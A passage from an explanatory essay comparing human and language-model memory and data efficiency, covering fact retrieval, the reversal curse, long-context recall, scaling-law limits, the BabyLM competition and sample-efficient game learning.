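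Perception may also take up storage, but Zheng and Meister doubt that it takes much. They give the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganised to match. In a normal environment, edges point in all directions across 180 degrees, while these kittens saw a range of about 40 degrees. Learning this narrower range takes log2(180/40), or about 2 bits. The range is the same everywhere in the visual field, so the brain doesn't need to learn it separately for each point.

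This example is too simple to settle the question. Recognising thousands of faces, voices and materials depends on far more than the average direction of edges, and nobody has a good estimate of how many bits this recognition takes.

Another possibility is that the brain has so much spare capacity that it can store information redundantly and very inefficiently, for example by spreading each memory over many synapses. Zheng and Meister accept that this is possible but see little evidence that whole neurons serve as spare copies. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point in the visual field, and a small stroke in the visual cortex can leave a person blind in part of that field.

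Long-term memories might also lie partly outside the synapses. Cook (2026) reviews the evidence in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. The hippocampus replaces most of its spines every two weeks, while people can recognise nearly all their school classmates in yearbook photographs 50 years later, according to the review *Visual memory*. Fly larvae that learn to avoid a smell still avoid it as adults, although the relevant synapses break down during metamorphosis. Cook suggests that cells may store memories through the machinery that switches genes on and off. He calls part of this speculation, and most neuroscientists still think synapses hold memories. If he is right, a synapse count would miss the memories stored this way.

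#### Do the tests undercount?

What a memory test finds depends heavily on its method. *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye* (Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz, 2017) reports an experiment in which people saw a rapid stream of words printed over pictures, with each combination on screen for half a second. They were told to attend only to the words and watch for repeats. In a surprise test, they still recognised the pictures more often than expected by chance. Less sensitive tests had found no lasting memory of such pictures.

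Pair tests may also make memory look more detailed than it is. For *Massive memory revisited*, Cunningham, Yassa and Egeth (2015) tested the same 28 people in two ways after they had seen about 900 objects. When the new picture was similar to the old one, scores fell by 14 to 17 percent if people chose between the two pictures, and by 32 to 38 percent if they judged one picture at a time. Someone with only a rough memory of the original can still pick it from a pair because the other picture seems unfamiliar. The amount people could use of the same stored memories therefore depended on the test.

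The tests therefore probably undercount what people learn. But even if they missed 99 percent of it, and the true amount were 50 gigabytes instead of half a gigabyte, the cortex's estimated capacity would still be about 1,800 times as large.

This helps explain why language models recall so many more facts than people despite having less storage. People seem to be limited mainly by how fast they can take information in, so extra synapses wouldn't let them learn many more facts. At 2 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V3 could hold about 170 gigabytes of knowledge, over 300 times as much as a person could take in at 10 bits a second while awake over 19 years. Comparing usable factual memory instead of storage capacity puts the model far ahead of the brain, which agrees with the tests.

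### Facts that a model stores but can't retrieve

Models also fail to use information they hold. In a 2023 paper, Allen-Zhu and Li studied retrieval using invented biographies similar to those they later used to measure capacity. They trained a small transformer on six-sentence biographies of 100,000 people. Then they trained it to answer questions about half of these people, such as where a person had worked, and tested it on the other half.

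When each person had only one biography, the model learned the texts almost perfectly and could continue a biography word for word from its opening. But it correctly answered only about 10 percent of the questions about the second half of the people. Neither more training on questions nor a larger model solved the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li gave each person five biographies, with different wording and the facts in a different order, the score rose to about 97 percent.

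The researchers looked inside the networks to find out why. When the model had seen only one biography per person, it had linked the employer to all the text before it, including the birth date and the university, so a question that gave only the name didn't supply enough of that text. When the biographies were varied, the model had linked each fact to the name itself, so the name was enough to recall it.

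When Allen-Zhu and Li added several varied biographies for each person in a separate group of "celebrities", the model became much better at answering questions about people who still had only one. It had apparently learned a better way to store biographies. Mixing questions and answers into the original training, rather than adding them afterwards, also helped.

The same thing happens with real text. In 2024 Zitong Yang and colleagues at Stanford continued training Meta's Llama 3 8B on 265 books and articles, then asked it questions about them without letting it look at the texts. Training on the original texts didn't improve its score of about 39 percent. They then had another model write hundreds of millions of tokens of new text about the people, places and ideas in the originals. Training on this new text raised the score to about 56 percent.

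Developers now use this method in large training runs. The Chinese company Moonshot tested two ways of training on the same factual text for Kimi K2, its trillion-parameter model released in July 2025. Training ten times on the original text gave a score of 23.8 percent on a test of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewritten versions gave 28.9 percent. The model had the same number of parameters in both cases.

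Li's finding that parameter counts predict recall of obscure facts is consistent with this, because the web states many facts in several forms and Li's questions mostly asked for them in the direction they are usually stated. Parameter count predicts recall well when training has made the facts retrievable.

### The reversal curse

Retrieval can also fail when a question reverses the order of the training text. In September 2023 Lukas Berglund, Owain Evans and colleagues named this problem the reversal curse. They invented facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of *A Journey Through Time*", and trained GPT-3 on them. When given a description, the model supplied the name about 97 percent of the time if the training text had put the description first, but almost never if it had put the name first. In the second case, the model gave the correct name no higher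 probability than a random one.

GPT-4 showed the same weakness with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son. Web pages about Cruise mention his mother far more often than pages about her mention him.

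The cause is mostly the training method. A standard model learns to predict the next token, so a sentence that starts with a name trains it to go from the name to the description, but not the reverse. Allen-Zhu and Li found that even their well-trained models couldn't name a person from the facts in a biography unless the facts came before the name in some of the training text.

Models don't have this trouble with text in their context window. In 2025 Andrew Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models given a set of facts in their context window handled reversals much better than models trained on the same facts. The trained models improved greatly when the researchers had a model write out what followed from the facts and added this to the training text.

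Other training methods reduce the problem. In 2024, researchers at Meta trained models on both normal and reversed text, which largely removed the problem in their tests. LLaDA, a language model from February 2025, learns to fill in missing words anywhere in a passage instead of always predicting the next one. Its developers compared it with GPT-4o on lines from well-known Chinese poems. GPT-4o gave the next line correctly 83 percent of the time and the previous line 34 percent of the time. LLaDA, which has only 8 billion parameters, gave the next line correctly about half the time and the previous line over 40 percent of the time.

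The reversal curse still partly affects the leading models. In February 2026 Nitay Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, and separated facts a model hadn't stored from those it had stored but couldn't recall. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts tested. Many of the remaining errors were failures of recall, which were especially common for rare facts and reversed questions. When the models could reason before answering, they recalled a substantial share of the stored facts they had otherwise missed.

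Li found a much smaller benefit from reasoning, but the hardest questions were about facts the models may never have stored. For better-known facts, the leading models already have nearly enough storage, and better retrieval would help more than adding parameters.

### Memory for the current text

Language models also have a temporary memory for the text they are working on. In a transformer, this memory grows with the text because every layer saves a "key" and a "value" for each token. The key is a list of numbers that later tokens can be matched against, and the value is the information that a match passes on. When the model writes a new token, it compares the current position with all the saved keys and draws most heavily on the values whose keys match best.

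V3 uses a compressed form of this memory, with 576 numbers per token in each of its 61 layers. At 16 bits per number, each token takes up about 70 kilobytes, and a text of 128,000 tokens takes up about 9 gigabytes. V3 has a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens, so 17 bits are enough to identify one, and the text itself could be stored in about 270 kilobytes. The temporary memory is therefore over 30,000 times as large as the text. The extra space holds intermediate results that make the text quick to search and use.

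A recurrent model has a state of fixed size, which it updates after each token. It needs no more memory for the millionth token than for the tenth, so it can use far fewer computing resources on long texts. But it has to select what to keep before it receives the question.

The number of bits in such a state limits how much it can hold. A random seven-digit phone number contains log2(10^7), or about 23.3 bits, so a state of 1,000 bits can't reliably hold more than 43 such numbers, however well the model is trained. A transformer can look up any number in its context because it saves a separate entry for every token.

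#### State size and recall

In 2024 Simran Arora and colleagues at Stanford tested how much a model's recall depends on the size of its state. They gave models a list of pairs, such as A 4, B 3, C 6, and asked for the numbers paired with several of the letters. They trained several kinds of recurrent model with states of different sizes, and within each kind, models with larger states recalled more pairs. The researchers also proved that to solve the hardest version of the task, a recurrent model needs a state that grows in proportion to the length of the list.

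Some designs recalled more than others with a state of the same size, so state size doesn't fully determine recall. The best design in the study combined a recurrent state with exact memory of a few dozen recent tokens. It predicted text about as well as Mamba, a leading recurrent model of the time, but scored several points higher on tasks that required finding information in documents.

Samy Jelassi and colleagues at Harvard compared transformers with Mamba on copying and lookup, also in 2024. In one test, the models saw a phone book and had to give one person's number. When the book had about 70 entries or more, a transformer with 410 million parameters did better than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion, even though the Mamba model was better at predicting ordinary text (it had lower loss). Neither parameter count nor loss predicted which model would do better at that length.

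The size of the temporary memory ranks them correctly. Based on the published designs, the Mamba model's state holds about 5.2 million numbers, however long the text is. The small transformer stores about 49,000 numbers for each token, so its memory is larger than Mamba's after 107 tokens. A phone book with 70 entries takes several times that many tokens.

But the Mamba model was far below its theoretical limit. At 16 bits per value, its state has 84 million bits, enough in principle for 3.6 million phone numbers, yet it fell behind with fewer than a hundred. The model hadn't learned to pack phone numbers into its state that efficiently, and the state also has to hold everything else the model needs to predict the text. A bigger state makes better recall possible, and Arora and colleagues' experiments show that models use it, but the number of bits greatly overstates how much they can retrieve.

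Developers have responded by combining the two kinds of memory. Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, uses a fixed-size state in three of every four layers and the transformer's growing memory in the fourth. Moonshot's Kimi Linear, released a month later, uses the same ratio, which cuts the memory needed for long texts by up to 75 percent. The transformer layers let these models look up exact details that the fixed-size state may have lost.

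#### Recall over long contexts

A transformer keeps an entry for every token in its context window, but it doesn't always find the right one. In early tests, researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked the model about it in nearly the same words. Models became very good at this, partly because they could match words in the question to words in the text.

In February 2025, researchers at Adobe and LMU Munich removed this shortcut in a test called NoLiMa. One hidden sentence is roughly "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House", and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To connect the two, a model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden. GPT-4o scored 99 percent on short texts and 70 percent at 32,000 tokens, a quarter of its context window. At that length, most of the other models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts.

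Newer models do much better on some long-context tests. In OpenAI's MRCR test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as requests for a poem about the same animal, and the model has to reproduce the answer to a specified one. With eight such requests in up to a million tokens of text, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, scored 18.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, scored 76 percent. Both models could accept a million tokens, so the length of the context window can't explain the difference.

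## A child's words and a model's training text

By the age of 12, a child has heard or read roughly 100 million words. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 10.6 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many. A person hearing 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day would need about 900,000 years to hear that many. The amount of training text is the second input to the scaling law, but comparing synapses with parameters leaves it out, even though the gap in text is much larger than the gap between synapses and parameters.

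The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that a child hears up to about a million words a month, or as few as 100,000 in homes where people talk little. Regular reading adds about 10 million words a year. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while a leading model is trained on tens to hundreds of trillions.

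| Learner | Words | Multiple of a 12-year-old's 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 0.06 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot | 60 million | 0.6 |
| 20-year-old who heard little speech and doesn't read | 30 million | 0.3 |
| 20-year-old who heard a lot and reads a lot | 400 million | 4 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 1 trillion | 10,000 |
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 10.6 trillion | 106,000 |
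| Qwen 3 (2025) | 26 trillion | 260,000 |

Even among people, word counts are a poor guide to general ability. The two 20-year-olds' counts differ 13-fold, but Frank points out that a child who hears very little speech can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

Frank gives three possible explanations for the gap between people and models, and all could be partly right. Evolution may have prepared the brain for what it will encounter. Children may learn from their senses much of what a model has to work out from text. Children also learn language in conversation, from people who simplify their speech and respond to what the child says. He adds that some of the gap may come from the tests, since researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones in writing. Other writers suggest the brain's size as another explanation.

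A model's training text also has to cover far more than any one person learns, including dozens of programming languages and millions of obscure facts. Part of the gap between a child's word count and a model's therefore reflects breadth rather than slow learning. To measure that part, researchers have to compare people and models on the same ability.

### What the senses add

Turing Award winner Yann LeCun has argued that a child takes in more data than a language model once vision is included. In 2024 he estimated that a child's 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying 10 bytes a second, deliver about 1,150 terabytes over the 16,000 hours the child is awake in its first four years. A training text of 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each takes up 20 terabytes, so the four-year-old has seen about 57 times as much data.

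A LessWrong essay disputing the views of the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes corrects several of LeCun's inputs. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured the signals leaving guinea pig retinas and estimated from them that a human retina, with about a million output cells, sends about 10 million bits a second. That is about 10 bits a second per fibre, while LeCun had assumed 80. The essay also counts the second eye as adding 20 percent instead of doubling the total, because the two eyes see mostly the same scene.

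With these changes, a child's eyes deliver 1.2 × 10^7 bits a second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits (300 terabytes) over the roughly 2 × 10^8 seconds a child is awake by age 12. The essay compares this with 40 trillion tokens of text, which hold about 20 terabytes of information at 4 bits per token. The child's total is still about 15 times larger.

But most of that visual data is repetitive. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the blogger Gwern Branwen gives the example of someone sitting in a room staring at a computer screen, whose eyes send millions of bits a second about a scene that hardly changes. He notes that a few hundred or a few thousand tokens are usually enough to represent an image, and that fairly small models can learn to produce images. Patel allows tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the senses by adulthood. Even the top of that range is hundreds of times smaller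 than the largest training texts.

The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as data. Zheng and Meister found a rate of 10 bits a second for human behaviour. At that rate, a 12-year-old has taken in only about 2 × 10^9 bits. The model has then taken in 80,000 times as much data as the child, whereas the child was ahead by a factor of 15 on the retinal figure.

People who lack a sense provide a more direct test. Byrnes thinks vision makes up more than 99 percent of the data that reaches the brain. If the amount of data explained how people learn so much from so few words, people born blind should need vastly more language or end up much less capable, but they do neither. Byrnes considers blind and deafblind people about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense matters directly. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million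 tokens of language. Gwern is more cautious, saying that blind and deaf people do much worse on language tasks but often score normally on reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

This is strong evidence against an explanation based on volume, but one based on contact with the world could still be right. A blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears how one event leads to another. According to the LessWrong essay, a child who first hears the word "zebra" while someone points at one already knows what an animal is and only has to attach a label. A model trained on text must build the idea of an animal from the way words are used together. A small amount of experience might be enough to provide such ideas, but nobody has measured how much is needed.

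Adding pictures to a model's training has not so far reproduced the effect, though labelled photographs are a poor substitute for a child's years of handling things. Gwern reports that adding pictures has not greatly changed how fast loss falls with more data. In BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on roughly a child's amount of text, no 2024 entry that learned from both text and images beat the organisers' own models.

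### What evolution can pass on

The human genome has roughly 3 billion base pairs at 2 bits each, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. A model with 5 trillion parameters takes up almost 7,000 times as much space. The genome has only one bit for every 25,000 synapses in the cortex, and it has to describe the rest of the body too. Newborns therefore can't inherit a trained network stored in the genome. Patel uses this argument to reject the idea that evolution did the equivalent of a model's pretraining.

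The limit still leaves room for some knowledge. 6 billion bits could hold as much as a network with 3 billion parameters, at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that a whole language takes only 12.5 million bits. No baby inherits English, since any healthy baby can learn any language, but a genome could easily encode a rough understanding of objects, other people and events. Some psychologists think infants have such "core knowledge" from the start.

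A genome could also hold the design of the learner, which takes far less space than the knowledge the learner acquires. The program that trains a language model can be a few hundred lines long, while the parameters it produces take up terabytes. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone suggests that evolution's main contribution was a set of reward signals, such as curiosity, pain and interest in other people, that direct a child's learning towards useful things. Patel finds this more plausible than inherited knowledge. Byrnes has written extensively about such rewards but, according to the essay, doubts that they explain much of the difference in data efficiency.

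#### A head start without any words

One experiment shows how general preparation for learning can reduce the text a model needs. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, first trained models on moving patterns unrelated to language. Each pattern was a 12-by-12 grid, with each cell in one of ten states. At every step, a small random network set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Each sequence used a different network, so the model had to work out a new rule from earlier steps to predict the next one.

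The researchers used file compression to measure how regular the sequences were and discarded the most predictable ones. They trained models with between 400 million and 3 billion parameters on 164 million tokens of the remaining sequences, then on ordinary text, code or mathematics.

These models reached the same loss up to 1.6 times as fast as models that started from random parameters, and usually ended with a perplexity 4 to 6 percent lower. The patterns were better preparation than 1.6 billion tokens of web text. On a set of school mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, the share solved rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 percent. Most of the benefit came from the attention layers, which relate each token to earlier ones.

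A genome has room for the short program that generates such patterns, but not for all the parameters a large model would learn from them, so a brain could inherit the program but would have to do the learning itself. However, a 1.6-fold saving is tiny compared with the 100,000-fold gap. Evolution may have found much better preparations, or many that add up, but the experiment gives no reason to think that one of this kind is enough.

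### How far size can go

Larger models learn more from each token. If a parameter is like a synapse, the brain is many times larger than any current model, and people might need less text for that reason alone. The scaling law implies a limit to how much a larger size can reduce the text needed.

A model is compute-optimal if no other split of the same compute between parameters and text would give a lower loss. Training compute is 6ND, so a developer who makes the model 1 percent larger has to use about 1 percent less text. This lowers the size penalty, A/N^α, by about α percent and raises the data penalty, B/D^β, by about β percent. At the best split, the two changes cancel:

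α × size penalty = β × data penalty

The size penalty is therefore β/α times the data penalty, and the two together are (1 + β/α) times the data penalty. If the number of parameters now grows without limit, the size penalty disappears. The model can then reach the same loss with a data penalty (1 + β/α) times as large as before. The data penalty is proportional to 1/D^β, so the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

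(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is 1.82^3.57, or about 8.5. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. They refitted the law to 240 of the original training runs, using results read off a chart. Their exponents, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, give a factor of about 7. Neither factor depends on the model's original size.

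Patel rounds the limit to 10 and concludes that no increase in size could make current models as data-efficient as people. For a brain-sized model with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 200 million tokens, the law predicts a size penalty close to zero but a data penalty of 1.95, for a loss of 3.64. It predicts the same loss for a model with 69 million parameters, fewer than GPT-1 had, trained on 1.7 billion tokens.

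#### Models trained on more text than the optimum

Few models in wide use are compute-optimal, because developers train small models on extra text to save on running costs. Such a model has a large size penalty and a small data penalty, so replacing it with a model of unlimited size saves much more text than replacing a compute-optimal one would. The table applies both sets of constants to two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

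| Model | Text saved (Hoffmann's constants) | Text saved (Besiroglu's constants) | Tokens still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any compute-optimal model | 8.5-fold | 7-fold | Depends on the model |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 5-fold | 11-fold | 3.2 or 1.4 trillion |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 55-fold | 170-fold | 270 or 90 billion |

Model size could therefore account for a factor of more than 100 in some comparisons, which Patel's figure of 10 does not include. But a model of unlimited size would still need at least 90 billion tokens to match the smaller Llama, about 450 times what a person encounters by adulthood. The saving looks large mainly because the smaller Llama had stopped gaining much from extra text.

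#### Outside the fitted range

These calculations extrapolate the law far beyond the models it was fitted to. The largest of Hoffmann and colleagues' models had about 16 billion parameters, and all of them were trained on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. A network with 100 trillion parameters is more than 6,000 times larger, and 200 million tokens is 1/25 of the smallest amount of text used in the fit. Such a network would have 0.000002 tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the law already seemed to fail below 0.4 tokens per parameter, and they left five such runs out of their main fit because the losses were unexpectedly high. If anything, then, the law predicted that large models trained on little text would perform better than they did.

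*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) confirms that Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on splitting compute survives changes to the analysis, but that advice concerns models with a sensible balance of parameters and text. For unbalanced ones, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found errors of several percent in the predicted loss. The original law simply adds the two penalties, as if the benefit of more text had nothing to do with the model's size. They raise the sum of the penalties to a power k before adding E, which lets size and text affect each other:

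L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

On two large sets of training runs, the best value of k was between 0.31 and 0.45, compared with k = 1 in the original law. The derivation above still holds, because the best split balances the same two terms, only with different exponents. The fits that Videau and colleagues report for the two formulas imply limits between 2.6-fold and 14-fold. The largest models in their tests had 25 billion parameters, so models with 100 trillion could behave differently, but none of these fits suggests a saving of thousands-fold.

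A deeper problem with placing a person on any of these curves is that people are bad at predicting the next token. Gwern notes that even GPT-2, from 2019, seems to predict text better than people do, though it is far worse at nearly everything people use language for. A high predicted loss for a brain-sized model is therefore consistent with what people can do. The assumption that a learner needs a low loss to reason well holds fairly well among language models but evidently not for people.

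### Training with 200 million tokens and unlimited compute

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) at Stanford trained models on 200 million tokens of web text, close to the amount a person encounters, to see how low the loss could go with no limit on compute. They studied this because the compute that developers use for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by about 3 percent.

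The obvious methods, repeating the text and making the model larger, soon stopped helping. After too many repetitions, the model began to memorise the text and got worse at predicting new text. A model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million.

The remedy was much stronger weight decay, a rule that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step and so makes memorising harder. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, larger models were always better, and the loss followed a simple curve, where N is in billions of parameters:

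loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

Kim and colleagues then trained several models on the same text, each with a different random start, and averaged their predictions. This helped more than making a single model larger. They expressed each result as the amount of text the standard method would have needed to match it.

| Method, with 200 million tokens | Text saved |
|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.1-fold |
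| One model of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 2.3-fold |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75-fold |
| Unlimited models of unlimited size (extrapolated) | 5.2-fold |

The first two rows are evidence against the idea that size explains human data efficiency. Going from 1.4 billion parameters to infinitely many raises the data saving only from 2.1-fold to 2.3-fold. By this curve, a network the size of a brain would save little more data than one that fits on a single graphics chip. The curve comes from only four model sizes, so it can't rule out a sudden improvement at much larger sizes, but it shows no sign of one.

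The benefit doesn't require a large final model. The researchers used eight models with 300 million parameters each to write new text, then trained one model of that size on a mixture of the new text and the original. That model kept 83 percent of the improvement. Even when the new text came from a single model, training on the mixture produced a better model of the same size.

Kim and colleagues found a larger saving in data when they started with a model that was already trained. They continued training the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2 on mathematical text. Eight copies trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for one copy trained in the usual way on the full 73 billion. The researchers count this as a 17.5-fold saving, though part of it came from better training settings that the larger run didn't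 use.

Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Zitong Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the connections between documents to help a model learn more from a fixed collection of text. It finds pairs of documents on related subjects, trains a model to write the second from the first, and then uses that model to write new documents from the whole collection, which keep the subject but may change the angle or style. Models with 3 and 6 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, achieved up to about 60 percent of the improvement in question answering that 20 times as much original text would have given. A trillion tokens is still thousands of times as much language as a person encounters.

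Byrnes objects to using such results to compare models with people. A developer with plenty of compute and little text can sensibly train on the same page 16 times or have a model write variations on it. But a person replaying a memory is mostly not taking in anything new, so he argues that, for people, replay takes the place of fresh experience. On this view, extra passes over the text should count as extra data, which would make the models' savings even smaller.

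### Grammar needs less text than reasoning

The BabyLM competition, which began in 2023, tests what dozens of teams can get a model to learn from a child's amount of text. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth round, which adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The two main contests allow 100 million and 10 million words. By Frank's estimates, a child hears 10 million words in ten months in a talkative home or in about eight years in a quiet one. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited training to the equivalent of ten passes over the full allowance.

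Wilcox and colleagues (2025), reviewing the first round, conclude that a model can learn general rules of language from a human-sized amount of text and that these rules hold up well in tests, though the models did not learn them the way people seem to. The gap of 100,000 therefore largely disappears for grammar, and a large model needs its trillions of tokens for other things.

Abilities that depend on using information from earlier in a text are much weaker. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries from the public ranking for 10 million words, as of 8 September 2026. The entries' scores on three of the tests were as follows.

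| Test | Range of scores | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair | 67–73% | 50% |
| Saying where an object is after several moves | 17–29% | About 20%, with five options |
| Judging everyday physical actions | 36–41% | 37.5% |

The top entry came from Qiushi Engine, an automated research system at Zhejiang University that read the literature, designed the experiments and ran them. In its final stage, the system hid more of the words near each word the model had to predict, so the model had to use words further back. If a text says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, a model can often predict "drawer" because keys and drawers tend to appear together. It learns to track the move only if that shortcut fails. The change contributed to a small rise in the overall score across nine measures, from 42.02 to 42.25. Most entries were within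 two points of the top.

The rounds also give some evidence on Frank's third explanation, conversation. In 2025 the organisers added a contest in which a larger model could correct the learner's writing or give it feedback. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that some entries beat the organisers' models, but scores were generally higher in the ordinary 100-million-word contest. The most popular approach was again to give the model easy text before hard text, as parents and schools do, but changes to the network's design or to the training task worked better. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), the 2025 winner on language tasks with 10 million words learned by filling in hidden words, and its training method changed which words were hidden as the model improved.

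None of this reproduces a parent talking about the toy in a child's hand, so it is weak evidence against the importance of conversation. Gwern gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that if children learned efficiently because they choose what to learn, they should choose well. Instead, they will watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random.

The most important failure is in learning from instructions. A child can hear the rules of a game and then play it. Large language models can similarly pick up a new task from a description or a few examples in the context window, which researchers call in-context learning. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing entrants this way but found that models trained on so little text could not do it reliably. They cite a 2022 study in which the internal circuits that in-context learning requires appeared only after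 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The competition's limit of a billion words, counting repeats, is about 1.4 billion tokens. The models may therefore be limited by the amount of training as much as by the amount of text, and training longer on the same 100 million words would help to separate the two effects.

### A different curve, unfair comparisons or a different kind of training

Patel concludes that people are on a different scaling curve from current models and learn by a method that nobody has yet reproduced. He points out that models still learn slowly after pretraining, when they no longer lack general knowledge. Developers pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single professional skill, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. An educated person can learn a new programming language with far less teaching.

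The LessWrong essay attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons and the brain's size. Adults draw on years of experience when they learn something new, while a new network starts with random parameters. Once a model has background knowledge, it can also learn quickly, and a leading model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example in its context window. Developers have also had little reason to use less text, because new text was cheaper than the extra compute needed to learn more from each page. The essay predicts that known methods will close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more compute.

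The point about background knowledge works well for skills that adults learn quickly, such as driving, but it is weaker for a first language. A one-year-old has had only a year of sights and sounds, and blind children learn to talk without the sights. The argument from size looks weaker still, since the scaling law and Kim and colleagues' experiment both suggest that extra parameters stop helping long before they make up the difference. Patel's conclusion fits this evidence better, but "a different curve" describes the gap without showing whether the cause is the brain's learning method, its inherited design or something else.

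Byrnes also thinks the brain learns by a different method. He thinks the picture of the brain as a language model with 100 trillion parameters is coherent but wrong. The brain keeps learning throughout life, for example, and the small circuits of the cortex look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He has guessed that the right method would let a single consumer graphics chip train a system as capable as a person. The LessWrong essay puts the requirement at least a thousand times higher.

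Gwern combines the argument from size with one about training, based on "grokking", which researchers have seen in small networks learning arithmetic. The network first memorises its examples and fails on new ones. Much later, if training continues with enough pressure against memorising, it can switch to a general method that also solves the new ones. Gwern suggests that large language models rely on memorised facts and shortcuts, while the brain arrives at general methods because it is so large and learns from so little. This would also explain why people forget most of what they read but make fewer baffling mistakes than the models do.

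Gwern proposes training a network with perhaps 100 trillion parameters on about 100 million varied, carefully chosen words. The size of each adjustment to the parameters would repeatedly rise and fall, to push the network out of memorised solutions. He calls the proposal speculative, and Kim and colleagues' results give it mixed support. Strong pressure against memorising made larger models better, as he would expect, but the benefit of size levelled off. Gwern can reply that a sudden switch away from memorising would not show up in a smooth curve fitted to much smaller models.

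Memory is a bigger obstacle than compute to training a 100-trillion-parameter network on a child's amount of text. By the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, one pass over 140 million tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and a hundred passes would take less than half the compute used to train GPT-4. But the parameters alone would fill about 550 B200s at one byte each, and training needs several times that much memory. Gwern knows of almost no research on language models above 10 trillion parameters. If such a network learned to reason like an adult from a child's amount of text, the brain's synapse count would matter after all, but only in combination with a training method that no current model uses.

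## Learning from experience: games, driving and new work

People also learn by doing things and seeing what happens, and for years machines needed far more practice at this than people did. A person can become a competitive StarCraft player with less than a year of play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, reached the top league of human players in 2019 after training on much more. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Then it spent 44 days playing against versions of itself. DeepMind's published figures imply about 300,000 new decisions a second across 12 agents training side by side. At about 0.37 seconds of game time per decision, that adds up to roughly 13,300 years of play.

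DeepMind had little reason to limit how much its systems practised, because simulated games take few resources to run. Later experiments are more informative because they limit practice.

### Two hours of Atari

In the Atari 100k test, a system gets 100,000 decisions to learn each of 26 old video games. Each decision lasts four frames, so this is just under two hours of play per game, about as much practice as the human testers had. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports scores on a scale where random play is 0 percent and the human score is 100 percent. Its system had a mean score of 243 percent and a median of 129 percent.

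The average hides a wide spread:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Share of the human's gain over random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 1,244% |
| Asterix | 210 | 8,503 | 61,810 | 743% |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 118% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 29% |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.1% |

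People scored higher on 11 of the 26 games. On nine of those, they also beat every other AI method in the comparison.

#### Practising inside a model

EfficientZero V2 gains so much from two hours of play because it learns a model of the game and uses it to plan. It has four main parts, all neural networks. The first turns the screen into a compact list of numbers, called the state. The second takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the points the action will earn. The third proposes actions, and the fourth estimates how many points will eventually follow from a state.

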